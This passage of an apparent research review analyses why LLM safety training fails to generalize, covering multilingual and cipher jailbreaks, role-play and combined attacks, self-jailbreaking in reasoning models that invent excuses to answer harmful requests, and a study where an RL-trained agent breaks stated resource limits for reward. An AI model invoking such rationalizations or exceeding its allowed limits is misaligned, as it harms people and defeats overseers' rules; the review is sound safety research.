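The wide differences Bugaud found between topics are also compatible with the dominant factor, because a factor describes how models compare with one another. His five models kept a similar order from topic to topic, with an average rank correlation of 0.68, and all of them gave more help with surveillance than with trafficking.

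### Models that are less safe in English

Most work on multilingual safety finds that models fail more often in languages with little training data. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in 22 of 61 configurations, where English was the least safe of 10 languages. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Since configurations of the same model behave alike, the count of models is more informative. With each model at a single setting, six of the 16 models showed the reversal.

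A model might appear safe in Javanese because it doesn't understand Javanese. The researchers audited Grok, the only model family that showed signs of this, by having a smaller OpenAI model look for replies that showed Grok hadn't understood. The percentages in the last column come from dividing their published counts.

| Language | Unsafe replies from Grok | Unsafe replies after the correction | Replies showing incomprehension |
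|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% | 0.6% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% | 4.0% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% | 1.8% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% | 0.7% |

Incomprehension affected 2.2% of replies across the three low-resource languages, and removing those replies changed each rate by less than one point. Incomprehension could explain the whole gap between Javanese and English only if it accounted for roughly three replies in ten instead of one in 25.

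The audit counted every refusal as a sign of understanding, so a model that refuses most requests in Bengali, harmful or not, would pass. The test set cannot reveal this habit because it contains only requests meant to be harmful, with no matched harmless ones. The first experiment in the Welsh case would show whether a model refuses indiscriminately.

The reversal contradicts the simplest version of the coverage account, in which a model is safest where it has the most safety data, because English presumably has the most at each of these companies. But mismatched generalization doesn't imply that refusal works well in English. The eight Grok configurations that answer without long reasoning gave unsafe replies to 35.4% of the English requests. This reflects poor safety training in general, and explaining it doesn't require a coverage gap.

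It is still unclear why these models do better in Bengali, at 18.8%. Zhang and colleagues offer no mechanism, but they suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently. Helpfulness training may also be mostly in English, and in these models helpfulness may carry over to other languages less well than refusal does. This would be the reverse of the Base64 result, where helpfulness carried over further. It would also mean that a developer can't predict the safest language from the safety data alone, because safety in a language depends just as much on how well helpfulness carries over to it.

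The requests were originally in English, so they may work better in English. Zhang and colleagues reply that this should affect every model family, and it did not. The pattern also appeared on XSafety in 22 of 53 configurations, though these now included eight from OpenAI and eight fewer from Grok than before.

Other evidence still points to weaker safety outside English, so the reversal seen in some families isn't the general rule. In the Stanford data, OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that, for several models, attacks that fail in English succeed after translation, and that versions adapted to local culture expose further failures. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the internal refusal signal for harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of language and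 model, less than 10% of the English signal remained.

### Judges and hidden data

Model judges can make mistakes, and they may make more of them in some languages than in others. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's judgments with those of two of the paper's authors on 30 replies per language. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The average kappa was 0.96 for English but about 0.73 for Chinese and Bengali and 0.74 for Javanese. The human evaluators relied on machine translation for most languages.

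Errors of this size probably can't account for the gap between 35.4% and 18.8% in the Grok results. They matter more for DeepSeek, whose overall unsafe rate was only about 3%. The rate for one DeepSeek configuration was 2.8% with GPT-5.2 as the judge, 3.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 2.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reversal that depends on differences of about one percentage point could therefore disappear with a different judge.

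The lack of access to companies' safety data is a harder obstacle. Nobody outside xAI knows how much of Grok's safety training was in English, so the claim that English is its best-covered language is an assumption. Outsiders can use an ordinary chat interface to test ability, recognition and the effect of removing an instruction. They need permission to fine-tune the model before they can add safety data, and only someone who controls the training can change the weights of its objectives. Olmo 3 is an exception because its data and models are public. A researcher could search its safety examples for a given form of request, confirm that the form is missing, and then run all five experiments.

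## What the two hypotheses predicted and what has happened since 2023

Researchers who can't see a company's training data can still test the two hypotheses by comparing what the hypotheses implied in 2023 with how later models behaved. Wei and colleagues' remarks on the effects of scale, meaning larger models and more data, contain several predictions. The table lists each one with a result that would contradict it.

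| Prediction | Hypothesis | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| A successor to GPT-4 might follow instructions in ROT13, which GPT-4 could not do reliably | Mismatched generalization | Later models still can't read simple ciphers |
| New abilities open new unprotected inputs, so larger models can be less safe on inputs that smaller ones can't read | Mismatched generalization | Models refuse harmful requests in newly readable forms as reliably as in plain English |
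| Scale alone does not make refusals extend as far as abilities | Mismatched generalization | Refusals learned in one form carry over to every other form the model understands |
| The same kinds of conflict defeat later generations, even if the wording has to change | Competing objectives | Role play and similar inputs stop working |
| Larger models are no better at resisting those conflicts | Competing objectives, read strongly | Attack success falls as models become more capable |
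| Combinations of techniques are the hardest to defend against | Both | Defences against single techniques also stop combinations |

Wei and colleagues worded most of these predictions cautiously. They wrote that GPT-5 "might" be able to follow ROT13, which no result can strictly contradict. The table's prediction that larger models resist conflicts no better is stronger than their claim, which was only that scale would not resolve the conflict. The table includes it because a conflict that almost never makes a large model fail matters much less than one that often does.

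### Ciphers that newer models can read

Later models have borne out the forecast. In 2023, most of GPT-4's replies to requests in ROT13 showed that it had not understood them. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that GPT-5 models and Gemini 3 can communicate in a cipher in which GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 produced only gibberish, and that this ability gives attackers a new method. Sending the original 32 requests to GPT-5 in ROT13 would test the forecast more directly, but a model that can communicate in such a cipher would very probably understand ROT13.

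*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, measures the wider trend. It examines the "jailbreak tax", the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when a question reaches it inside a jailbreak. A model that has to decode a question first may answer it less well. The team put harmless biology questions from five multiple-choice tests into 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. They tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score for each jailbreak, as a determined user would.

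Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five Claude models, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points) under jailbreaks, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7% (7.1 points). Much of the difference came from how well the models decoded ciphers. In transcripts from three of the models, decoding success correlated closely with answer accuracy (0.79), and Opus 4.5 decoded four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Role play and other jailbreaks without ciphers reduced Haiku's accuracy substantially but had very little effect on any stronger model. The loss from complex ciphers shrank more gradually as the models became more capable.

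Even strong models still lose some performance when jailbroken. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that require several steps of reasoning, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. The loss grew with the amount of text a jailbreak added. In a preliminary trial on a longer agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards lost 40%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that decoding competes with reasoning for the same capacity and that small errors then build up, but they did not test this.

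The fall from 33.1% to 7.7% comes from a single company's models and combines a stronger model with longer reasoning, so it isn't an effect of size alone. The questions were also harmless, so the models had nothing to refuse. The study therefore supports one half of the mismatched generalization hypothesis, that abilities extend to more kinds of input as models improve, but it doesn't show whether refusals extend with them.

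### Are the newly readable inputs unprotected?

A model that learns to read a new form must refuse a larger share of the harmful requests it understands, or it will answer more of them. On ROT13, GPT-4 seemed to understand 12 of the 32 harmful requests and answered five of those. If it had understood all 32 and refused at the same rate, it would have answered about 13. To still answer only five, it would have had to refuse 84% instead of 58%.

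Small models are still at the earlier stage, where they fail to understand encoded requests. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) describes small open models that said they had decoded a Base64 request and then did something unrelated. Mistral 7B answered a request for help with a cyberattack by giving a recipe for tomato sauce. The study classes such replies as comprehension failures. If a test counted them as safe, a later version of the model that could read Base64 would appear to have become less safe even if its safety training had not changed.

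The evidence so far partly supports the prediction. Stronger models can read more forms of input, and the cipher study found that attackers can exploit at least one newly readable form. But how unsafe a model is on these inputs depends on whether it refuses harmful requests written in them, and developers change their safety training between generations. A larger model with better safety training may well be safer on a cipher than its predecessor would have been if it could read the cipher equally well.

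### Conflicts between goals in later models

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that capability helps a model to resist. In each trial, one language model, the attacker, tried to get another, the target, to answer a harmful request. The attackers used tactics that human testers use, such as role play, emotional appeals and requests spread over several messages. The team tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 requests from HarmBench. They allowed up to 25 attempts per request and counted a request as answered if any attempt succeeded.

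They measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker was more capable and less often when the target was. The success rate declined gradually as the target's score approached the best attacker's, about 0.62, and fell quickly beyond that. The fitted curve explained 83% of the variation in how vulnerable the targets were, after the team excluded four early Llama models that resisted attacks far better than expected from their scores.

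Panfilov and colleagues then expressed the success rate as a function of the gap between the two models. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, both as fractions, the gap is

δ = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(t / (1 − t))

and the typical trend for the attack success rate A is

log(A / (1 − A)) = 1.73δ − 0.79

They forecast the success of human testers by assuming a fixed human score of 0.898. The table applies the formula to a tester with that score and to targets of increasing capability.

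| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.62 | 89% |
| 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.898 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 11% |
| 0.98 | 2% |

The last rows are rough because a few questions near the top of the exam's scale change the gap a lot. The forecast also depends on the attacker not improving. If attackers improve as fast as targets, the gap stays at zero and the predicted rate stays at 31%, however capable both become. Wei and colleagues expected an arms race in which models help produce the attacks, and the finding that stronger models make better attackers supports that expectation.

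Panfilov and colleagues can't fully separate capability from safety training, since companies rarely disclose how much safety training a model received. The four early Llama models show that safety training matters. Llama 2 is known for refusing even harmless requests, and the smaller Llama 3 model appears to have been trained against this kind of attack. The most capable target was OpenAI's o3, which several generations of models have since overtaken.

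Comparisons within one family of models hold more of the training constant, but their results conflict. Panfilov and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that computer-generated suffixes work less well on larger Qwen2.5 models. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found the opposite trend in Google's Gemma 3 family.

| Gemma 3 model | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.2% |
| 4 billion | 8.6% |
| 12 billion | 15.6% |
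| 27 billion | 14.5% |

The researchers read the replies and found that the larger model often began with an ethical disclaimer and then gave the harmful content in full, while the smallest simply refused. The disclaimer suggests that the model recognized the harm, so such a reply looks more like helpfulness prevailing over safety than a failure to understand the request. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports something similar. Safety generally improved with size in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, but the largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, often treated malicious aims as if they were reasonable research assumptions.

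Some conflicts also persist in the newest commercial models. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor that summarized Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, the model is more susceptible to harmful requests presented as fiction, role play or mock-ups. In 2023, Claude v1.3 was almost immune to role play. A vendor's summary is weak evidence for a comparison across three years, but it suggests that resistance to one kind of conflict may not last.

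The same kinds of conflict have persisted in later models, as predicted. A stronger reading of the prediction is that larger models are no better at resisting these conflicts. Panfilov and colleagues' results contradict that as a general rule, though the Gemma 3 family is an exception that supports it.

This is compatible with the Anthropic results. In Zhou and colleagues' formula, attack success depends on whether a model understands a request, whether it refuses and how good its answer is. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that understanding and answer quality improve with capability. Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that refusal also improves for requests in ordinary language. When a model becomes able to read a cipher, attack success depends on whether refusal improves faster than understanding and answer quality. Neither study measured refusals on such newly readable ciphers.

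### Reworded, restructured and combined inputs

Several studies since 2025 have tested whether refusals carry over between forms of the same request. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, found that models respond more or less safely to equivalent requests depending on whether they arrive in one message or several, in one image or several, or in translation. Long, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, found that models safety-tuned on one way of altering text fail on even slight variations of it. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, report that combining attack techniques raised the attack success rate on a small open model from OpenAI from 14.3% to 71.4% in a test with 70 requests.

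These results support the prediction that refusals do not automatically extend as far as abilities. They also support the prediction about combinations, though there is little data so far. Zhu and colleagues found that longer jailbreaks reduce a model's accuracy more. This used to give some protection against combinations, because a model that loses track of a complicated input gives a poor answer, but the protection weakens as models improve.

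The main evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report for the model it released in September 2026, describes training Astra against attacks written by other models. In each fixed set of jailbreaks used for testing, half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied none of the training data. Astra refused most of the requests in these sets. It also did better than its predecessors against attackers that adapt over several messages, which were "quite different" from those used in training. If refusals extended only to the exact kinds of attack in the training data, Astra should have been about as easy for held-out attackers to break as before.

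The result is encouraging, but it covers a narrower change than the 2023 examples. Two attacker models from the same company, pursuing the same kinds of harm, may have more in common with each other than a new cipher has with English. OpenAI also points out that its attackers wrote the fixed tests to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score badly. Some of Astra's advantage over them may come from how OpenAI chose the prompts.

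### The newest evaluations, by form of input

Developers and outside testers now report results for several forms of input, though seldom for disguised text. OpenAI tested Astra without its product filters and gave a further figure for cyberattacks in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic published reports on Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both titled *System Card* (2026). The language results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, come from *Section 8*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's report. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards.

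| Form of input | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks | GPT-6 Astra | refused 91.5%, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions | GPT-6 Astra | resisted 99.99% |
| Malicious instructions inside outside text, such as a web page | GPT-6 Astra | resisted 99.79%, up from 96.23% |
| Harmful requests that combine text and images | GPT-6 Astra | generally safer than GPT-5.6 Sol |
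| Single harmful requests | Claude Opus 5.5 | slightly less safe than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances |
| Conversations over several turns | Claude Opus 5.5 | safer on biological weapons, less safe on surveillance and influence operations |
| Malicious tasks for a coding or computer-use agent | Claude Opus 5.5 | refused least often of the models compared |
| Harmful requests in seven languages | Claude Mythos Preview | minimal differences between languages |
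| One attempt to get help with chemical weapons | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% succeeded |
| One attempt to get help with chemical weapons | Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% succeeded |

The rows use different tests and scoring rules, so comparisons between companies mean little. Within one company's results, though, the form of the input clearly matters. Opus 5.5 was only slightly less safe than its predecessor on single requests, but as an agent it refused malicious tasks less often than any other model Anthropic compared. It also helped most with legitimate security work and with dual-use tasks, which can serve defence or attack. A model that helps more with both malicious and legitimate tasks has shifted its balance from safety towards helpfulness, as the competing objectives hypothesis would predict.

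By contrast, OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refuses fewer harmless ones. This means that GPT-5.6 had not reached the best available balance, the Pareto front that Peláez-González and colleagues describe, so a developer could improve both qualities at once. It doesn't show that Astra has reached the front, or that the trade-off disappears there.

Even when each attempt has a very low chance of success, a determined user can still have good odds over many attempts. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% success rate per attempt would give about a 51% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, and a 5.7% rate would give about a 95% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next similar one, so the true figures should be lower. Still, a small percentage does not prove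 that a coverage gap has closed.

Tests can also have the same gaps as the training data. Anthropic ran the single-message tests in its *Claude 4.1 System Card* only in English, so Claude Opus 4.1's score of 98.76% harmless replies does not measure its behavior in other languages. The Mythos Preview tests covered Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, but not languages such as Yoruba and Khmer, in which Aziz and colleagues found that models refused far less. An independent evaluation, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), covered 18 languages as well as images. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

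A model's safety also depends heavily on who built it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, describes the same tests run on four frontier models. An attacker could reliably get past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, but the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. Because all four were frontier models, general capability is unlikely to explain the difference. These tests cover each company's safeguards as a whole, including any filters, so they provide weaker evidence about safety training than OpenAI's tests of the bare model do.

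### Forecasting failures or naming them afterwards

In 2023, the mismatched generalization hypothesis correctly predicted that new vulnerabilities would appear in forms of input that models had just learned to read. It did not predict how large they would be, or which of the forms that models could already read were weak. Nobody could have used it to work out in advance that GPT-4 would refuse most requests written in look-alike symbols but answer far more when the request was placed among unrelated ones. The weakness to past-tense questions fits the hypothesis well, but researchers found it by testing. Several model families were also least safe in English, although a forecast based on the amount of safety data would have made English the safest language.

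The claim that some unprotected input exists is almost impossible to refute, because a language model accepts an enormous number of inputs and a single failure would confirm the claim. A useful test needs a narrower claim that researchers write down before they look at the results.

Suppose a new model can read a cipher that its predecessor could not, harmless questions confirm this, and the developer states that the safety data contains nothing in that cipher. Researchers then send the same harmful requests in the cipher, in plain English and in a form that both models could already read. Mismatched generalization predicts that the new model will answer more of them in the cipher than in English. If it does not, and the same happens with other new abilities in models from several developers, then refusals are extending along with abilities and the hypothesis no longer explains current failures.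 Testing one model would not be enough, because Chang and colleagues found that chance differences between pretraining runs affect which inputs get through.

The test would need about 140 requests in each form, more than the 32 in the first 2023 set, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 2% success rate in English and 10% in the cipher. It would also need harmless requests in the cipher as a control. Some public evaluations already include such controls for other inputs. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and one of its five tests checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

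For competing objectives, developers could train a model to put safety first when given some conflicting demands, and researchers could then check that it resists new ones but still obeys such demands in harmless requests. Astra's 99.99% on instruction hierarchy is a step towards such a result, but it covers only whether a user can override instructions from a developer or OpenAI. The same model still failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests.

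## Reasoning training added after safety tuning

Developers often take a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and train it further on mathematics or code, so that it writes a long chain of thought before it answers. If the later data contain no harmful requests, the model gets no practice at refusing while its parameters change. Qi and colleagues also found that safety tuning mostly teaches a model to open with a refusal. A reasoning model instead opens by restating the problem and planning a solution, and its safety data contained no examples of refusing after such an opening.

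### Self-jailbreaking

In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Yong and Bach measured the effect by comparing nine open reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, to the chat models they were built from. Some of the reasoning models had learned to reason from worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning. Each model received 313 plainly worded harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and GPT-5 graded the final answers from 1 to 5. The chat models answered fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning models answered 60% to 95%.

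An answer needed a score of only 2 to count as unsafe, which means a mostly unhelpful reply with one useful detail. A stricter threshold would probably not have changed the results much, because about 90% of the 102 replies that the researchers studied most closely scored 3, which means an accurate outline with some specifics.

Part of the explanation is what Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking, in which the model makes up an excuse in its chain of thought for answering a request, one the user never offered. Asked for a plan to steal customers' card details, the model s1.1-7B wrote that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, and then gave the plan. Other excuses were that the request was for a story or a research project, or that some legal exception applied. s1.1-7B had learned to reason from only 1,000 problems, and the researchers found none of its usual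 excuses in that data.

The models could still recognize harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaks, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked three of the reasoning models whether each request was safe or unsafe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. Every request in that test was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%, but the chains of thought are separate evidence that the models recognized harm.

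Self-jailbreaking accounted for only 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the share much higher, at nearly 80% of the unsafe replies they analysed and 93.7% for DeepSeek-R1. They used a broader definition, covering any reply in which the model notes the risk and then answers anyway. In more than half of their cases, the model had decided that a warning was enough. Their requests also came from WildJailbreak, which contains many disguised requests, so the user had often already supplied an excuse for answering.

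### Compliance and perceived harm

To see what had changed inside s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach compared its activations with those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model it was fine-tuned from. They found a compliance direction by telling the chat model either to always help or to always decline, then measuring the difference in its activations. They found a direction for perceived harm similarly, by telling it either to label requests as harmful or to label them as harmless. The two directions had a similarity of only about 0.1, much like the harm and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues reported in ordinary chat models.

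At the end of a harmful request, before either model had written anything, the chat model's activations pointed strongly away from compliance, while those of s1.1-7B pointed strongly towards it. Training on the 1,000 reasoning problems had therefore shifted the model towards answering harmful requests.

The model's chain of thought then shifted it further toward compliance. The researchers measured the model's activations before and after each sentence that contained an excuse. They then had the model rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone and measured again. Sentences with excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed compliance by −0.2 and perceived harm by 0.1. Everything before the sentence was identical, so the excuse very probably caused the shift. Strengthening the perceived-harm signal just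 after an excuse also turned many of the harmful answers into refusals.

It is less certain whether s1.1-7B perceived the requests as harmful at the outset, because the result depended on how the researchers calculated the direction. The requests looked harmless when they calculated it from the tokens of the model's replies, but clearly harmful when they used the tokens of the prompts. The fall in perceived harm at the excuses appeared with both methods.

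### Fifty safety examples

Yong and Bach then retrained s1.1-7B from the chat model with a few safety examples mixed into the 1,000 reasoning problems. The examples came from STAR-1, a public set of 1,000 harmful requests with written-out safety reasoning. The reasoning in each example covers the kind of request, the relevant usage policy and why the request breaks it, and ends in a refusal. Fifty examples cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on tests of science and mathematics. Yong and Bach repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the attack success rates.

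| Type of input | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety examples | Llama reasoning model | With 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| Requests reworded in the past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% | 89.4% | 17.2% |
| Start of a compliant reply supplied | 92.1% | 14.6% | 93.8% | 14.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

The safety examples contained only plain requests, so the improvement on the other rows is due to generalization, though it is incomplete. Adding more of the same data barely helped, and a Llama model trained on the whole STAR-1 set still answered 21.4% of the WildJailbreak requests. RECAP, a method that trains models on flawed reasoning, reduced that to 11.3%, so the kind of example seems to matter more than the number.

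About 37% of the safe replies from the retrained s1.1-7B still contained one of these excuses in the chain of thought. The model refused anyway, probably because its compliance score had fallen. Monitoring chains of thought for such excuses would therefore raise many false alarms.

### A coverage gap, forgetting or compliance

Mismatched generalization suggests that safety training did not cover the chain of thought. The model learned to refuse at the start of a reply, and this did not carry over to replies that begin with several hundred tokens of problem-solving. The 50 examples fit this explanation well because they supplied the missing kind of text.

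A model that can switch its reasoning on and off provides a cleaner test, since its parameters stay the same. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran it on four sizes of Qwen3. Switching reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size:

- from 47.1% to 52.8% with 0.6 billion parameters
- from 31.7% to 40.8% with 1.7 billion
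- from 16.4% to 18.9% with 4 billion
- from 18.3% to 20.0% with 8 billion, a difference small enough to be chance

When the researchers also counted harmful content in the chain of thought, which users of open models can read, the increases were 5 to 13 points. Reasoning makes these models less safe, but they gave most of the unsafe answers even without it. Qwen3's developers trained it to work both with and without reasoning, so the gap might be wider in a model whose developers had added reasoning without considering safety.

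The evidence for forgetting is that refusal can weaken without any long reasoning, as it did when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned small safety-tuned models on school mathematics. Yong and Bach reject forgetting as the explanation for their own models because the models still recognized harm. But harm recognition and refusal are separate signals, so a model could lose refusal and still recognize harm. The quick success of 50 examples doesn't settle whether the models forgot, because the researchers mixed the examples in from the start and may have prevented the loss of refusal rather than taught something new.

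Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, found direct evidence that a model can still recognize harmful requests while refusing fewer of them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 reasoning examples and judged the replies to 300 harmful requests. The share of replies that fulfilled the request rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model. A simple classifier using the models' activations could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones 98% of the time. But after fine-tuning, a second classifier that predicted whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

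They then added a penalty to the reasoning training, with no safety examples at all:

loss = prediction loss + γ × average of [(h_new − h_old) · S]²

Here S is the direction that separates refusing from complying, h_old and h_new are the activations before and during the new training, and the average runs over a chosen set of layers. The penalty grows when the activations move along S. The researchers set its weight, γ, to 0.5. Adding the penalty brought the rates back to 10.0% and 11.3%. If preserving the old activations is enough to restore refusal, the earlier safety tuning must have covered more of the new behaviour than the coverage account implies.

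However, Zhu and colleagues found that the harmful answers were concentrated in replies with extended reasoning, and that in the larger model the penalty worked mainly by making extended reasoning rarer. Both findings would be expected if the chain of thought were the unprotected part.

The remaining possibility is a general shift towards compliance, which would be a case of competing objectives. Every reasoning problem ends with a solution, so the model learns to respond to requests by solving them. The compliance scores of s1.1-7B support this explanation, but they measure movement along a direction that the researchers defined by the difference between helping and declining. A model would move along it whether it had forgotten how to refuse or become more eager to help. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking questions that the model should decline for reasons unrelated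 to harm, such as those with no answer. A general shift towards compliance should weaken those refusals as well.

The three accounts overlap in the experiments so far. In s1.1-7B, the change came partly before the reasoning, which the chain of thought cannot explain, and partly during it, which simple forgetting does not predict. Reasoning training also does not always make a model less safe. Zhu and colleagues looked for cases in which safety fell while reasoning held steady or improved, and found none in a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B, although reasoning got worse in some of those cases. Results vary widely even for models trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 25.3% unsafe answers in their study to 80.2% in Yong and Bach's. The training data, test requests and judges all differed, so no single rate describes the effect of reasoning training.

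### Adding safety after the reasoning

A developer who discovers the damage late can add safety training to the finished reasoning model, but this can harm its reasoning, a loss researchers call a "safety tax". *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance does not drop.

The Qwen3 study by Mao and colleagues measured both safety and reasoning. In the table, the safety figure is the average attack success rate over five tests covering direct requests and jailbreaks, and the reasoning figure is the average score on four tests of science, mathematics and code. STAR-1 and SafeKey are existing methods of adding safety reasoning, and the last two rows show the study's own methods.

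| Safety training added | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% unsafe, 81.3 reasoning | 36.3%, 83.6 | 39.8%, 85.8 |
| STAR-1 | 16.2%, 79.6 | 17.4%, 79.6 | 14.9%, 77.0 |
| SafeKey | 9.4%, 73.5 | 8.1%, 75.2 | 9.6%, 75.0 |
| Rewritten reasoning | 11.5%, 79.9 | 8.0%, 83.2 | 6.1%, 84.9 |
| Self-check added | 11.5%, 80.8 | 8.7%, 83.3 | 9.9%, 83.6 |

The study's two methods, rewriting and self-check, both start from the model's own chain of thought. Rewriting keeps the part that identifies the risk and replaces the part that justifies ignoring it. Self-check leaves the faulty reasoning in place, adds a passage that corrects it, and trains the model only on the correction and the final answer. Also training on the faulty reasoning raised the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 26.8% to 59.8%. Rewriting lowered the largest model's reasoning score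 by less than one point, while SafeKey lowered it by almost 11.

The loss of reasoning ability from safety tuning therefore seems to depend heavily on how much the safety data differ from the model's own output. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with s1.1-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on STAR-1 raised the model's safety score to 98.4% but weakened its reasoning. Fine-tuning on safety data refined to resemble the model's own output preserved more of its reasoning ability.

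This is also the closest thing to a test of whether the order of training matters. Yong and Bach trained the same model with examples from the same safety set and saw no loss of reasoning, but they used only 50 examples and mixed them in during reasoning training. An experiment that varied the order and kept the number of safety examples fixed would show how much of the difference comes from timing.

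Repair can also work with very little data. Latif and colleagues took VibeThinker-3B, an open reasoning model, and made 30 slightly altered copies of it at each step. They scored the copies' replies to 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests and moved the model towards the better-scoring copies, while pulling its parameters back towards their starting values. Unsafe output fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the model got one fewer answer right on a 200-question mathematics test. Without the pull towards the starting values, the rate fell only to 13.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. This was a single training run on one model, and the researchers had already used the test requests in earlier trials.

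### When the reward favours a violation

Although mathematics problems don't reward a model for causing harm, reinforcement learning on practical tasks can, if breaking a rule produces a better result. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built such practical tasks for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that could use software tools. In one, the model had to complete computing jobs with a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit, but the tools let the model exceed it. Shen checked that the model could always finish the job within the rules, and that some forbidden course of action earned more reward than any permitted one.

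One version of the model trained on the task reward alone. Another lost a fixed penalty λ = 1 if it broke the limit at any point:

reward = task reward − λ × (1 if there was any violation, otherwise 0)

The penalty makes obedience the best strategy only if λ is greater than the difference in value between the best forbidden result and the best permitted one. If those results were worth 1.0 and 0.7, for instance, λ would have to be above 0.3. The table shows 48 attempts per model in each setting.

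| | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Broke the limit and gained by it | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Finished the job with no violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Verified work score under the limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Verified work score with a larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward made the model better at the work but worse at obeying the limit. A developer who looked only at the work score would have seen an improvement. Even when tasks with this conflict made up only a quarter of the data, the rate of profitable violations reached 97.9% after 128 rounds of training.

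This is almost purely a conflict of objectives. The model was given the rule in every task, so missing coverage can't explain why it learned to break it. The penalty changed the balance between the goals, and the resulting behaviour carried over to new situations. The model stayed within limits that were worded differently, and within separate limits for each account, although training had used a single overall limit. When it was allowed more, it used the extra allowance. On 32 office-style tasks in which the rules for evidence changed partway through, the model trained with the penalty finished 89.1% without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the model trained without it.

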